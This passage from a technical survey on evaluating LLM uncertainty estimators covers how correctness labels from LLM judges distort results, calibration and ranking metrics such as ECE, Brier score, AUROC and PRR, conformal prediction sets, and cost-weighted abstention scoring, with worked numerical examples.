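Both kinds of faulty marking mislabel 20% of the answers. When the errors are random, Method A still scores higher than Method B. In the last row, only the 60 short correct answers are marked correct, and 100 of the 140 answers marked wrong are long. Method B ranks every answer marked correct above those 100 and ties it with the other 40. Each tie counts as half, so Method B's AUROC is (100 + 20)/140, or 0.86.

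Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in real data. Two baselines that used only answer length did well under word-overlap and embedding functions but came last under model judges. To find out which functions to trust, the researchers had four people mark each of 450 answers. Model judges agreed best with the people. They were also the least affected by length, because extra words that leave the meaning unchanged do not lower a score based on meaning. ROUGE-L recall also ignores answer length, but it agreed less well with people, and a model can exploit it by listing several cities along with Paris.

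The human markers had instructions to ignore their own knowledge and compare each answer with the reference. Their agreement with the judges therefore shows that the judges compare texts well, but not that the references are correct.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) supports the finding with a different judge, GPT-4o mini. It tested answers from Mistral 7B, as Santilli and colleagues had, and added Llama 3.1 8B. For Mistral 7B on NQ-Open, switching from ROUGE-L to the judge lowered the AUROC of perplexity, a length-normalized token probability, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower figure; relative to 0.852, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy's AUROC fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729, so the method rose from fourth of six to first. On 200 human-marked answers, agreement with people was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE. The sample was chosen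 to include many answers on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

Even random marking errors distort calibration. If a judge accepts right answers with probability q₁ and rejects wrong ones with probability q₀, and true accuracy is θ, then *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the bias in measured accuracy as:

(1 − q₀) + θ(q₀ + q₁ − 2)

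If a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of incorrect ones, a model with a true accuracy of 90% has a measured accuracy of 82%. If the model's average confidence is 0.90, it would seem overconfident by eight percentage points, even though its average confidence equals its true accuracy.

### Choosing a function to suit a method

If results depend on the correctness function, a researcher can pick one that favors a particular estimator. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this could help by counting how often each of 14 estimators ranked in the top three on question-answering tests, first with labels from a range of model judges and then with whichever correctness function favored it most.

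| Method | Top three with averaged judges | Top three with the most favorable function |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Probability of the whole answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Length-normalized semantic entropy | 56.2% | 66.7% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |

Copying the correctness function from an earlier paper can have the same effect, even if the researcher doesn't intend to cheat. The last row also complicates the case against answer length. Even with averaged judges, length was in the top three on almost a third of the tests, more often than perplexity. Some of its apparent value comes from faulty marking, but models may also give longer answers when they lack the relevant knowledge.

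Model judges add randomness, because a verdict can change with the prompt, the model family or a second run. With one judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC reached 0.04, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.08. Many published differences between methods are smaller than that, though some of the variation should cancel out when the same judge grades every method.

The paper's main remedy is to compute AUROC separately with each of several judges, varying both model and prompt, and average the results. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and adding more beyond about ten helped little. Judging is cheap because the replies are only a few tokens long, and all the judge calls in the study cost about $40. However, each judge's random errors pull its AUROC towards 0.5, and averaging doesn't correct this or remove a bias that all the judges share.

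Ielanskyi and colleagues also propose tests that need no judge:

- **Tasks that a program can check.** They used BigCodeBench, where unit tests check the code a model writes, and COLLIE, where a program checks whether a text meets constraints.
- **Unanswerable questions.** The estimator should report more uncertainty on these than on ordinary questions.
- **Damaged inputs.** They shuffled a growing share of the words in a passage and checked whether uncertainty rose with the damage.

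To combine results from all these tests, they compared the methods two at a time on each combination of dataset and model, counted the higher AUROC as a win, and summarized the wins with Elo ratings. A method rated 400 points above another has odds of about ten to one of doing better on a given combination. The ratings don't account for the margin of each win, so a tiny but consistent advantage can look large. No method led on every kind of task.

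COLLIE also revealed a weakness in the judges. Two texts can both meet its constraints and have nothing else in common, so comparing an answer with a reference is a poor way to tell whether the answer is correct. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, ranked the methods in an order that correlated with the ranking from the exact checks.

### Tasks with one exact long answer

Long answers are harder to mark because someone must first split them into claims, and both the splitting and the checking can go wrong. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, avoid both steps with a benchmark called SALT. A program generates its problems, each with a single correct output that is known in advance. The six main tasks are:

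- multiplying matrices
- computing the Kronecker product of two matrices
- replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner
- predicting the output of a Python function
- working out which logical variables are true
- listing all words of one kind in a passage, in order

SALT's six tasks contain 1,748 problems and 54,797 units, such as one number in a matrix, and each unit is marked by exact match. Testers can generate new problems as needed, which prevents contamination.

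Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models. Confidence scores ranked whole lines, such as a matrix row, better than single units. Within a single answer, many models had a unit-level AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, so their scores did little to locate the exact mistake. Scores based on token probabilities beat stated confidence and P(True) on both calibration and ranking.

The best score for ranking was the sum of the log-probabilities of a unit's tokens, without correction for length. SALT's labels come from exact answers, so a length-biased judge cannot explain this result. Ielanskyi and colleagues likewise found that length normalization hurt in almost every setting, including code checked by unit tests. Dividing out length to avoid a marking bias could therefore discard useful information, so it is safer to fix the marking.

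Reasoning before answering made models more accurate, but it made their confidence scores worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. The size of this effect is unclear because the main results show a 23.3% fall in AUROC, while an appendix shows a median fall of about 5% for models trained to reason and 2% for prompts that ask for reasoning. Calibration improved, but according to a statistical analysis, this was because accuracy rose.

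The researchers also used SALT to test how errors spread. In the DNA task, each letter depends only on the matching letter of the input, so an earlier mistake should not lead to a later one. Yet when the researchers replaced correct earlier letters with wrong ones, the models made more mistakes afterwards. The increase was at least twice as large as the reduction from correcting wrong letters.

SALT gets these exact labels by using tasks with no paraphrases, disputed facts or ambiguous questions, which cause much of the difficulty in ordinary use. Its ranking of confidence scores agreed fairly well with the ranking on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems (a correlation of 0.68 for line-level AUROC), but only weakly with the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. An estimator's success on SALT is therefore poor evidence that it will work on factual questions.

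The labels also depend on word position. If the correct list is "red blue green" and a model writes "blue green", SALT compares "blue" with "red" and "green" with "blue", and marks both words wrong. A model that was rightly confident in both colors then looks overconfident. When Amit and colleagues aligned the two lists before marking, measured accuracy rose, most of all on the logic task. They kept the strict rule because a correct number in the wrong row of a matrix is still an error, but that reason is weaker for lists of words.

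### A marking procedure

1. **Use exact checks where the task allows them.** For free text, fix the answer format first. In *The Illusion of Progress*, showing models five example answers generally narrowed the gap between ROUGE and the judge, though a large gap remained for Mistral.

2. **Audit the marking against people.** Have at least three people mark 200 or more answers from each tested model, and measure how often the judge rejects right answers and accepts wrong ones. With 200 answers, the margin on a 10% error rate is about four percentage points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows why each model needs its own audit: applying one correction to two models can reverse the comparison between them.

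3. **Look for shared bias.** Compare the judge's error rates on short and long answers, and on answers with high and low confidence. A clear difference between the confidence groups means that the errors are not random and may favor some estimators. With only 50 answers in a group, the margin grows to about eight points, so this step may need more human labels.

4. **Use at least four judges.** Vary the model family and the prompt, and leave out any model that also produces the confidence scores, because its errors as a judge may match its errors as an estimator. Compute AUROC for each judge before averaging.

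5. **Read the questions on which judges disagree.** When Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions with the most disagreement, most had obvious faults. One asked who became Canada's prime minister "in November last year", and another gave "(Wild) at" as the reference where "wild cat" was probably meant. Correct or remove such questions for every method alike.

6. **Report how sensitive the results are.** Give each estimator's score under each judge and at least one other correctness function, with a range of thresholds where one applies. Include answer length as a baseline. If two estimators change places under judges that passed the audit, the test has not established which is better.

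## Scoring calibration and ranking

Once every answer has a confidence score and a correctness label, a tester can measure calibration, which depends on the values of the scores, and ranking, which depends only on their order. An estimator can do well on one and badly on the other, so a test needs metrics for both.

In a test with ten answers, a model gives five answers a confidence of 0.9, and three of them are right. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.5, and two of them are right. Mean confidence is 0.70 and accuracy is 0.50, so the signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) is +0.20, which means the model is overconfident.

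### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy on average. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

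In the example, ECE is 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.5| = 0.20. This equals the signed gap because both groups are overconfident. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so it cannot replace the signed gap.

Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.30 in the example. Shorinwa and colleagues suggest it for safety-critical uses, where the worst case can matter more than the average. The measure is very sensitive to small bins, since a bin whose only answer is wrong and has a confidence of 0.9 has a gap of 0.9.

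Both metrics can change sharply when the confidence scores barely change. Suppose an estimator assigns a confidence of 0.5 to each of ten answers, five of which are correct. Accuracy is also 0.5, so ECE is 0. If confidence rises to 0.501 for the correct answers and falls to 0.499 for the wrong ones, and a bin boundary lies at 0.5, one bin contains only correct answers and the other only wrong ones. ECE rises to about 0.50.

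Smoothed ECE avoids this jump by replacing the bins with a moving average. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, define it in terms of the difference yᵢ − cᵢ, where cᵢ is the confidence in answer i and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

smoothed ECE = ∫ |(1/n) × Σ K(t, cᵢ) × (yᵢ − cᵢ)| dt

K is a bell-shaped weight, largest for answers whose confidence is close to t. Its width, σ, controls how far the smoothing reaches. With σ = 0.05, the small move from 0.5 raises smoothed ECE only to about 0.01, while the original ten answers still score 0.20.

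Błasiok and Nakkiran's method sets the width in proportion to the calibration error it finds. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) instead fixes it at 0.05 when testing language models, which makes the results easier to compare with ordinary ECE but slightly weakens the mathematical guarantees.

The Brier score needs no bins or smoothing. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, so lower is better:

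Brier = (1/n) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The three right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, the two wrong ones contribute 0.81 each, and the five answers at 0.5 contribute 0.25 each. The total is 2.90, which gives a score of 0.29.

The Brier score is proper, which means that an estimator gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer has probability p of being right, reporting c gives an expected score of (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when c equals p. The logarithmic score, which is −log c for a right answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one, is also proper, but it becomes infinite if a model states 100% confidence in a wrong answer.

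Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe a standard way to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + base rate

- **Reliability** is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Despite its name, lower is better. In the example it is 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.05.
- **Resolution** is the average squared difference between each group's accuracy and overall accuracy. It is higher when the score separates easy cases from hard ones. Here it is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.01.
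- **The base-rate term** is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), or 0.25. It depends only on how many answers are right.

Together these give 0.05 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.29. The split is exact when every answer in a group has the same confidence. The base-rate term makes Brier scores hard to compare across datasets, because it falls from 0.25 at 50% accuracy to 0.0475 at 95%. On a dataset with 95% accuracy, a score of 0.06 looks good but is worse than the 0.0475 that results from giving every answer a confidence of 0.95.

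### The constant predictor

In the example, an estimator that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25. Both scores are better than the original ones, but the estimator doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after reasoning, reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score.

The constant has a lower Brier score because the original scores' penalty for poor reliability (0.05) is larger than their benefit from resolution (0.01). If the estimator replaced 0.9 with 0.6 and 0.5 with 0.4, matching the accuracy of each group, ECE would also be 0 and the Brier score would fall to 0.24. The Brier score therefore rewards separating groups with different accuracy, but miscalibration can outweigh that benefit.

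Real estimators can have the same ECE and very different rankings. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. They kept each answer and its label fixed and computed the answer's average token probability after different prompts.

| Text before the answer | Mean score | Direction of error | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
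|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.149 | Underconfident in 18 of 20 settings | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Prompt that produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence | 0.732 | Overconfident in all 20 settings | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The prompt reversed the direction of the calibration error, as measured by the signed gap, and raised AUROC from barely better than chance to a useful level. Neither change is visible from ECE alone.

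### Measuring ranking

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The example has five right answers and five wrong ones, which make 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 9 pairs and ties in 12, so AUROC is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.60. The constant predictor gives every answer the same score, so every pair is a tie and its AUROC is 0.50.

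AUROC summarizes all possible thresholds, but a system usually operates at only one. The risk–coverage curve shows the error rate among accepted answers, called the risk, against the share of answers accepted, called the coverage, as the tester lowers the confidence threshold. Coverage has a different meaning for prediction sets, where it is how often the set contains the true answer. In the example, accepting only the answers at 0.9 gives a coverage of 50% and a risk of 40%. Accepting everything raises the risk to 50%.

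The area under this curve (AURC) is the average risk across all levels of coverage, and lower is better. It is about 0.44 in the example if answers with equal confidence are accepted in random order. AURC depends on the model's accuracy as well as the confidence scores. A model that is wrong 5% of the time has an AURC of about 0.05 even with random scores, so AURC is better for comparing whole systems than for comparing estimators on different models.

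The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) corrects for this. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, plot the average quality of the remaining answers as the system rejects more of the uncertain ones. They then compare the area under that curve with the areas for random rejection and for an oracle that always rejects the worst answers first:

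PRR = (area for the score − area for random) / (area for the oracle − area for random)

PRR is 1 for perfect ranking, 0 for random ranking and negative for anything worse. In the example, the areas are 0.565 for the scores, 0.500 for random rejection and 0.823 for the oracle, so PRR is 0.20. Unlike AUROC, PRR works with graded quality, such as a score from 0 to 1 for a translation, so the tester does not have to choose a threshold for counting an output as right.

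| Metric | What it measures | Example | Constant 0.5 | Scores changed to 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | Overall overconfidence or underconfidence | +0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum calibration error | Largest gap in any bin | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothed ECE | Average gap without fixed bins | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | Squared error of the confidence in each answer | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
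| AUROC | How often right answers outrank wrong ones | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Risk at 50% coverage | Error rate when the system accepts half the answers | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| PRR | Benefit of rejecting uncertain answers, relative to perfect rejection | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

A single ranking score can also hide large differences between short and long answers. Vashurin and colleagues grouped the outputs of two open models by length. The PRR of whole-answer probability fell from 0.71 for answers of one or two characters to 0.26 for answers over 210 characters. For a method that checks whether sampled answers entail one another, PRR was 0.64 on the shortest answers and 0.63 on the longest. A test made up mostly of short answers would therefore favor whole-answer probability, even if the answers in actual use are paragraphs.

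### How bins and sample size distort ECE

Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose four of the five answers at 0.5 had been right instead of two. That group would be underconfident by 0.30, and the answers at 0.9 would still be overconfident by 0.30. With a bin for each group, ECE would be 0.30. With one bin for all ten answers, mean confidence and accuracy would both be 0.70, and ECE would be 0.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, a binned calibration error never exceeds the true calibration error. It also proves that for any choice of bins, there is a case with a binned error of 0 and a true error of at least 0.49. In the paper's test of an image classifier, the calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

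Small samples usually have the opposite effect and raise the score, because ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance deviations in either direction add to it. If a perfectly calibrated model gave five answers a confidence of 0.9 and five a confidence of 0.5, its average ECE over many such tests would be about 0.15, and it would score 0.20 or more in 43% of them. The ten answers in the example therefore provide almost no evidence that the model is miscalibrated.

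Roelofs, Cain and colleagues measured this bias in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) by simulating data with a known calibration error, using score patterns from real image classifiers. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. Equal-count bins, which each hold the same number of answers, consistently produced less bias than equal-width bins, which each cover the same range of confidence. When scores cluster near 1, equal-width bins put most answers in the top bin and leave too few in the others to measure accuracy well.

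Stated confidence also clusters on a few round numbers near the top of the scale, so the simplest approach is to use one bin per distinct value, provided each value has enough answers. This avoids hiding errors inside a bin and having to choose arbitrarily which bin an answer at exactly 0.9 belongs in.

The simulations also showed that with fewer than 500 samples, ECE could reliably detect only calibration errors larger than 10 percentage points. Detecting a 2-point error took more than 10,000 samples. These figures are only a guide, because they come from one family of simulated calibration curves, but they suggest that a 500-question test is too small to show whether one estimator's ECE is two points lower than another's.

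Several methods reduce the bias or limit the damage:

- **Debiasing.** This method estimates how much of each squared gap is due to chance and subtracts it. For a bin with n answers and accuracy a, the correction is a(1 − a)/(n − 1). In the example it is 0.06 for each group, which turns the measured squared error of 0.05 into −0.01. A negative estimate means that the data show no detectable miscalibration. Kumar and colleagues took this estimator from weather forecasting and proved that it needs far fewer samples when there are many bins.
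- **The monotonic sweep.** Roelofs and colleagues start with a few equal-count bins and add more for as long as accuracy does not fall from one bin to the next. In their simulations, this had the lowest bias for realistic, miscalibrated models, while debiasing worked better for perfectly calibrated ones. The method assumes that accuracy rises with confidence. That assumption is risky for language models, since Vashurin and colleagues found some estimators with negative PRR.
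- **Adding the bin width.** *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) shows that ECE plus the average bin width is an upper bound on how far the scores are from a calibrated set of scores. With ten equal-width bins, this adds 0.10. The bound covers errors hidden inside bins but not sampling noise.
- **Learning the direction of the error.** *V-ECE* (2026) uses a separate recalibration function in place of bins. For the average absolute gap, the estimate is unbiased as long as this function correctly identifies whether confidence is too high or too low at each point. It doesn't have to get the size of the error right.

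No single number of bins is always best. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives upper bounds on the bias for both bin types, as well as the number of bins that minimizes it. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the best number grew with the sample size.

These corrections matter most when the calibration error is small. Kim and Kang compared stated confidence with token probability using four ways of estimating ECE. Changing the ECE estimator shifted the difference between the two methods' scores by only 0.005 to 0.027, while changing the text before the answer shifted it by 0.287. If two confidence methods differ by 0.20 in ECE, the choice of bins is unlikely to explain it. The same flaws can affect metrics that adapt ECE to conversations (ECE@T and InfoECE) or agent tasks (TC-ECE), where there may be few examples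 at each stage.

### Rescaling scores without changing their order

Recalibration replaces each raw score with a new one that better matches observed accuracy. Platt scaling, for example, fits two numbers, a and b, to a set of labeled answers and converts a raw score s with the formula:

new confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

If a is positive, a higher raw score always produces a higher confidence. Any such strictly increasing rescaling leaves AUROC, the risk–coverage curve and PRR unchanged, because these metrics use only the order of the answers, but it can change ECE and the Brier score a lot. So if one score has a higher AUROC than another on the same answers, the difference can't come from a strictly increasing rescaling.

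Some common methods do not preserve the order exactly:

- **Histogram binning** replaces every score in a bin with the accuracy of that bin. This creates ties, and it can reverse the order of two bins if the one with higher scores happens to have lower accuracy.
- **Isotonic regression** fits a curve that never falls, but the curve can have flat stretches, which create ties. Vashurin and colleagues used a variant designed to keep the order intact. Its confidence scores matched answer quality much better than simple linear scaling did, and its PRR was similar to that of the raw scores.
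- **Temperature scaling** divides a model's logits, the raw values behind its probabilities, by one constant. On multiple-choice questions, this can change the order between questions. Suppose that one question has two options at 0.50 each, and another has a top option at 0.48 with the rest spread evenly over three others. Dividing the logits by 0.5 leaves the first question's top option at 0.50 but raises the second's to 0.72.

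Converting scores with a separate curve fitted to each dataset preserves their order within each dataset but can change their order across the combined datasets. Testers should therefore compute ranking metrics on the raw scores.

A rescaling learned on one dataset can fail on another because it is fitted to how often answers with a given score were right in the original data. In the example, the rescaling turns 0.9 into 0.6 and 0.5 into 0.4. Suppose an easier dataset also has equal numbers of answers scored 0.9 and 0.5, but 95% of the first group and 70% of the second are right. Rescaling raises the ECE on this dataset from 0.125 to 0.325 because the new scores are far too low, but it doesn't change the ranking of the answers.

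Kim and Kang's results suggest that differences in accuracy cause this problem in practice. Token scores from the prompt that had produced the answers were high, averaging 0.732. When accuracy was above 50%, these scores were better calibrated than the low scores from the bare question in 8 of 10 cases, but they never were when accuracy was below 50%. Training a model to state its confidence has a similar limit. Shorinwa and colleagues note that the GPT-3 model trained on CalibratedMath did best on problems similar to its training data.

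Good calibration after rescaling is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on new tasks, unless the test data come from datasets that weren't used to fit the rescaling. Vashurin and colleagues fitted their rescaling on training data from all their datasets combined and tested it on other questions from the same datasets, so their results show only that the method works on a familiar mixture of tasks. A stricter test fits the rescaling on all but one dataset and measures calibration on the one left out.

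When the new setting differs, the practical remedy is to refit the rescaling on a small labeled sample from it. Platt scaling suits small samples because it fits only two numbers, while histogram binning estimates a separate accuracy for every bin. Kumar and colleagues combine the two methods by fitting a smooth curve and then averaging its values within each bin. The resulting scores take a limited number of values, so their calibration error is easier to measure. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the combined method had 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning.

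### The minimum to report

For each estimator and dataset, a test should report accuracy, the number of right and wrong answers, and three kinds of result:

1. **A calibration gap.** Give the signed gap and either debiased or smoothed ECE, and state the number and type of bins or the smoothing width. If the estimator's raw scores are not probabilities, say how the conversion worked and which data it used.
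2. **A proper score.** Give the Brier score next to the score of a constant equal to the dataset's accuracy. An estimator that cannot beat this constant has no practical value as a probability until someone recalibrates it, even if its ranking is good.
3. **A ranking metric.** Give AUROC for right-or-wrong labels or PRR for graded quality. If the system will reject answers below a threshold, add the risk and coverage at that threshold.

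Each figure needs a 95% confidence interval, usually computed with the bootstrap. The tester draws questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set, then recomputes the figure on that sample. After at least 1,000 repetitions, the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. If the test has several answers per question, the tester should draw each question with all its answers, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

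To compare two estimators, the tester should use the same resampled questions for both and compute an interval for the difference, as Kim and Kang did. This removes variation caused by some samples being easier than others. The bootstrap does not remove the bias in ordinary ECE, because resampling adds noise and tends to push the estimate up further. As a check, the tester can repeatedly simulate new labels from the confidence scores, marking an answer with a confidence of 0.9 as right 90% of the time, and recompute ECE each time. If the measured ECE falls well within the simulated range, the test has not shown that the model is miscalibrated.

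## Measuring conservativeness

An estimator can be conservative in two ways. Its confidence scores can be lower than the model's accuracy, which makes the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) negative. It can also return a larger set of candidate answers, called a prediction set, than it needs to include the true answer at a chosen rate. Shorinwa and colleagues want benchmarks to test conservativeness but give no formula for it, and researchers have not agreed on one.

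For confidence scores, testers should compute the signed gap separately for high and low scores, so that overconfidence in one range does not cancel out underconfidence in the other. For prediction sets, they should measure both coverage, which is the share of questions whose set contains the true answer, and average set size.

### How conformal prediction builds a set

Conformal prediction turns almost any confidence score into prediction sets with a chosen coverage. For four-option questions and a 90% target, it works like this:

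1. **Collect a calibration set.** Put questions with known answers to the model. This example uses 99.
2. **Score each question.** A common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means the model did badly.
3. **Find the threshold.** Sort the n scores from low to high and take the one at rank (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. With 99 questions this is the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.85.
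4. **Form the set for a new question.** Keep every option whose score would be at most 0.85, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives the four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two. If it gives one option 0.92, the set contains only that option.

The set is guaranteed to contain the true answer with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the accepted error rate, here 0.1. This holds for any model and any score, however poor, as long as the questions are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the new question with any calibration question would not change the probability of the data. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it falls among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time.

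The guarantee holds on average over questions. Prediction sets that cover 99% of the easier two-thirds of a dataset and 72% of the harder third still reach 90% overall, so testers should also check coverage by subject and difficulty. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so the coverage a tester gets with any one of them varies. The standard deviation is about three percentage points with 99 calibration questions and about one point with 999.

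### Why coverage and set size belong together

Neither figure means much without the other, as four invented methods for the same four-option questions show.

| Method | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| All four options every time | 100% | 4.0 |
| All four options on 90% of questions, chosen at random, and none on the rest | 90% | 3.6 |
| Conformal sets | 90% | 1.8 |
| The model's top option only | 70% | 1.0 |

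Always returning all four options gives perfect coverage but no information. The random method meets the coverage target exactly and is just as useless. Returning only the top option would score best on set size, although it misses the true answer on 30% of questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) warns that a method can look efficient by returning small sets that leave out the true answer, so it also reports a compactness score that counts only sets containing the true answer.

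A practical measure of conservativeness for prediction sets is measured coverage minus target coverage, reported with the average set size. To compare the tightness of two methods, a tester can adjust their targets until both reach the same measured coverage and then compare their average set sizes.

The size of the sets also depends on how the method scores the options. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses two scores, LAC and APS. LAC is the score from the example above. It gives the smallest sets on average but can cover too few hard questions and too many easy ones. APS adds up the options' probabilities from the highest down to the true option. It reduces that imbalance but produces larger sets.

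### Ranking models by set size

Ye and colleagues proposed comparing language models by set size as well as accuracy. They prepared 10,000 questions for each of five tasks: general knowledge, reading comprehension, commonsense inference, choosing a reply in a dialogue and choosing a summary. Each question had four ordinary options plus "I don't know" and "None of the above". They used half the questions for calibration, with a target coverage of 90%. The main comparison covered 11 open models with 6 to 14 billion parameters.

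Their best-known finding is that a more accurate model can be less certain. On the dialogue task, InternLM-7B was right 44% of the time and MPT-7B only 24%, yet InternLM's sets were slightly larger on average (3.63 options against 3.59). Its much higher accuracy should have produced clearly smaller sets. Instead, they were no smaller than those of a model that ruled out the two added options, which were never right, and guessed among the other four. Such a model would need about 3.6 options to include the right answer 90% of the time.

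Such reversals were less common than the finding suggests. On average across the five tasks, the six most accurate models also had the six smallest set sizes, in the same order. The set sizes were also measured at slightly different levels of coverage, which ranged from just under 90% to just over 95% on individual tasks.

The study is now mainly of historical interest because its general-knowledge questions came from MMLU. A model that scores 91.8% on MMLU meets a 90% target with its top answer alone, so its conformal sets would average about one option or fewer, and some could be empty. A 99% target would separate strong models better, but it requires at least 99 calibration questions to set a threshold and many more to set it precisely.

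### Sets for free-form answers

A free-form question has no fixed list of options, so most methods sample several answers and choose the prediction set from those. If none of the sampled answers is right, no threshold can produce a set that contains a correct one. Ye and colleagues ran into this problem when they sampled 20 answers to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. Coverage ranged from 77% to 89% across seven models, below the 90% target.

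Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, estimate the limit before they build any sets:

lowest achievable risk = calibration questions with no right sample / (n + 1)

If 150 of 999 calibration questions have no right answer among their samples, the lowest achievable risk is 15%, so a 90% coverage target cannot be met. In tests on six datasets with five models and 20 samples per question, coverage usually fell short of targets beyond this limit and closely matched or exceeded those within it. Drawing more samples lowered the minimum risk, but each increase helped less than the one before.

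When Li and colleagues also changed the confidence score that selects the answers, coverage stayed roughly the same but set size changed noticeably. Reaching the coverage target therefore mostly shows that the conformal step worked, and only the set size shows how good the estimator is. Merging near-identical answers also made the sets smaller, so a comparison of estimators should treat duplicates the same way for every method.

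The limit can be severe on harder questions. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) drew 50 answers per question and grouped those with the same meaning. With Qwen3-8B and a 90% target, coverage was 81% on TriviaQA and 37% on SimpleQA. These were exactly the shares of questions for which at least one sample matched the reference answer. The larger Qwen3-32B also produced a match for only 37% of the SimpleQA questions.

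The TriviaQA results also show that set size alone can be misleading. A simpler rule based on self-consistency had an average set size of 1.02, against 1.82 for Azizi's method, but its coverage was 78% instead of 81%. Some users would accept lower coverage for smaller sets, but they need both figures to decide.

One way around the limit is to let the set include an "abstain" label, which counts as correct when no sample matches the reference. A method can then raise its coverage by abstaining more often. Azizi's detector added the label to 46% of questions and reached 92% coverage under this broader definition. Another rule, which estimates the total probability of answers that have not yet appeared, reached 99% but added the label to 88% of questions. Azizi recommends reporting ordinary coverage, coverage with abstentions and the abstention rate together.

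### When an error costs more than a refusal

The signed gap treats overconfidence and underconfidence as equally bad. In many uses, a confident error does more harm than a needless refusal, and a cost-weighted score can express the difference. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes one with a confidence threshold t:

- a right answer scores 1
- "I don't know" scores 0
- a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t)

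If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p exceeds t. A system should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds t. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) traces this kind of rule to work by Chow in 1970. A wrong answer loses 9 points at t = 0.9 and 3 points at t = 0.75, although *Why Language Models Hallucinate* misprints the 3 as 2.

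Suppose two estimators each score 100 answers and the system uses t = 0.9.

| | Overconfident estimator | Underconfident estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in every answer | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Right answers | 65 | 95 |
| Signed gap | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| System's decision | Answer everything | Refuse everything |
| Score | 65 − 35 × 9 = −250 | 0 |
| Score with the right decision | 0 | 95 − 5 × 9 = 50 |
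| Points lost | 250 | 50 |

Both estimators have an ECE of 0.30, but the overconfident one loses five times as many points. At t = 0.5, the system would be right to answer every question and would do so with either estimator, so neither estimator's miscalibration would lower the score. Testers should therefore report the score at several thresholds. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a version that gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. This leads to the same decisions and keeps high thresholds from dominating an average.

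Choosing the threshold t is harder. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which depends on the problem, the application and the users. It suggests stating a threshold in the prompt, even a somewhat arbitrary one, so that the same rule applies to every model.

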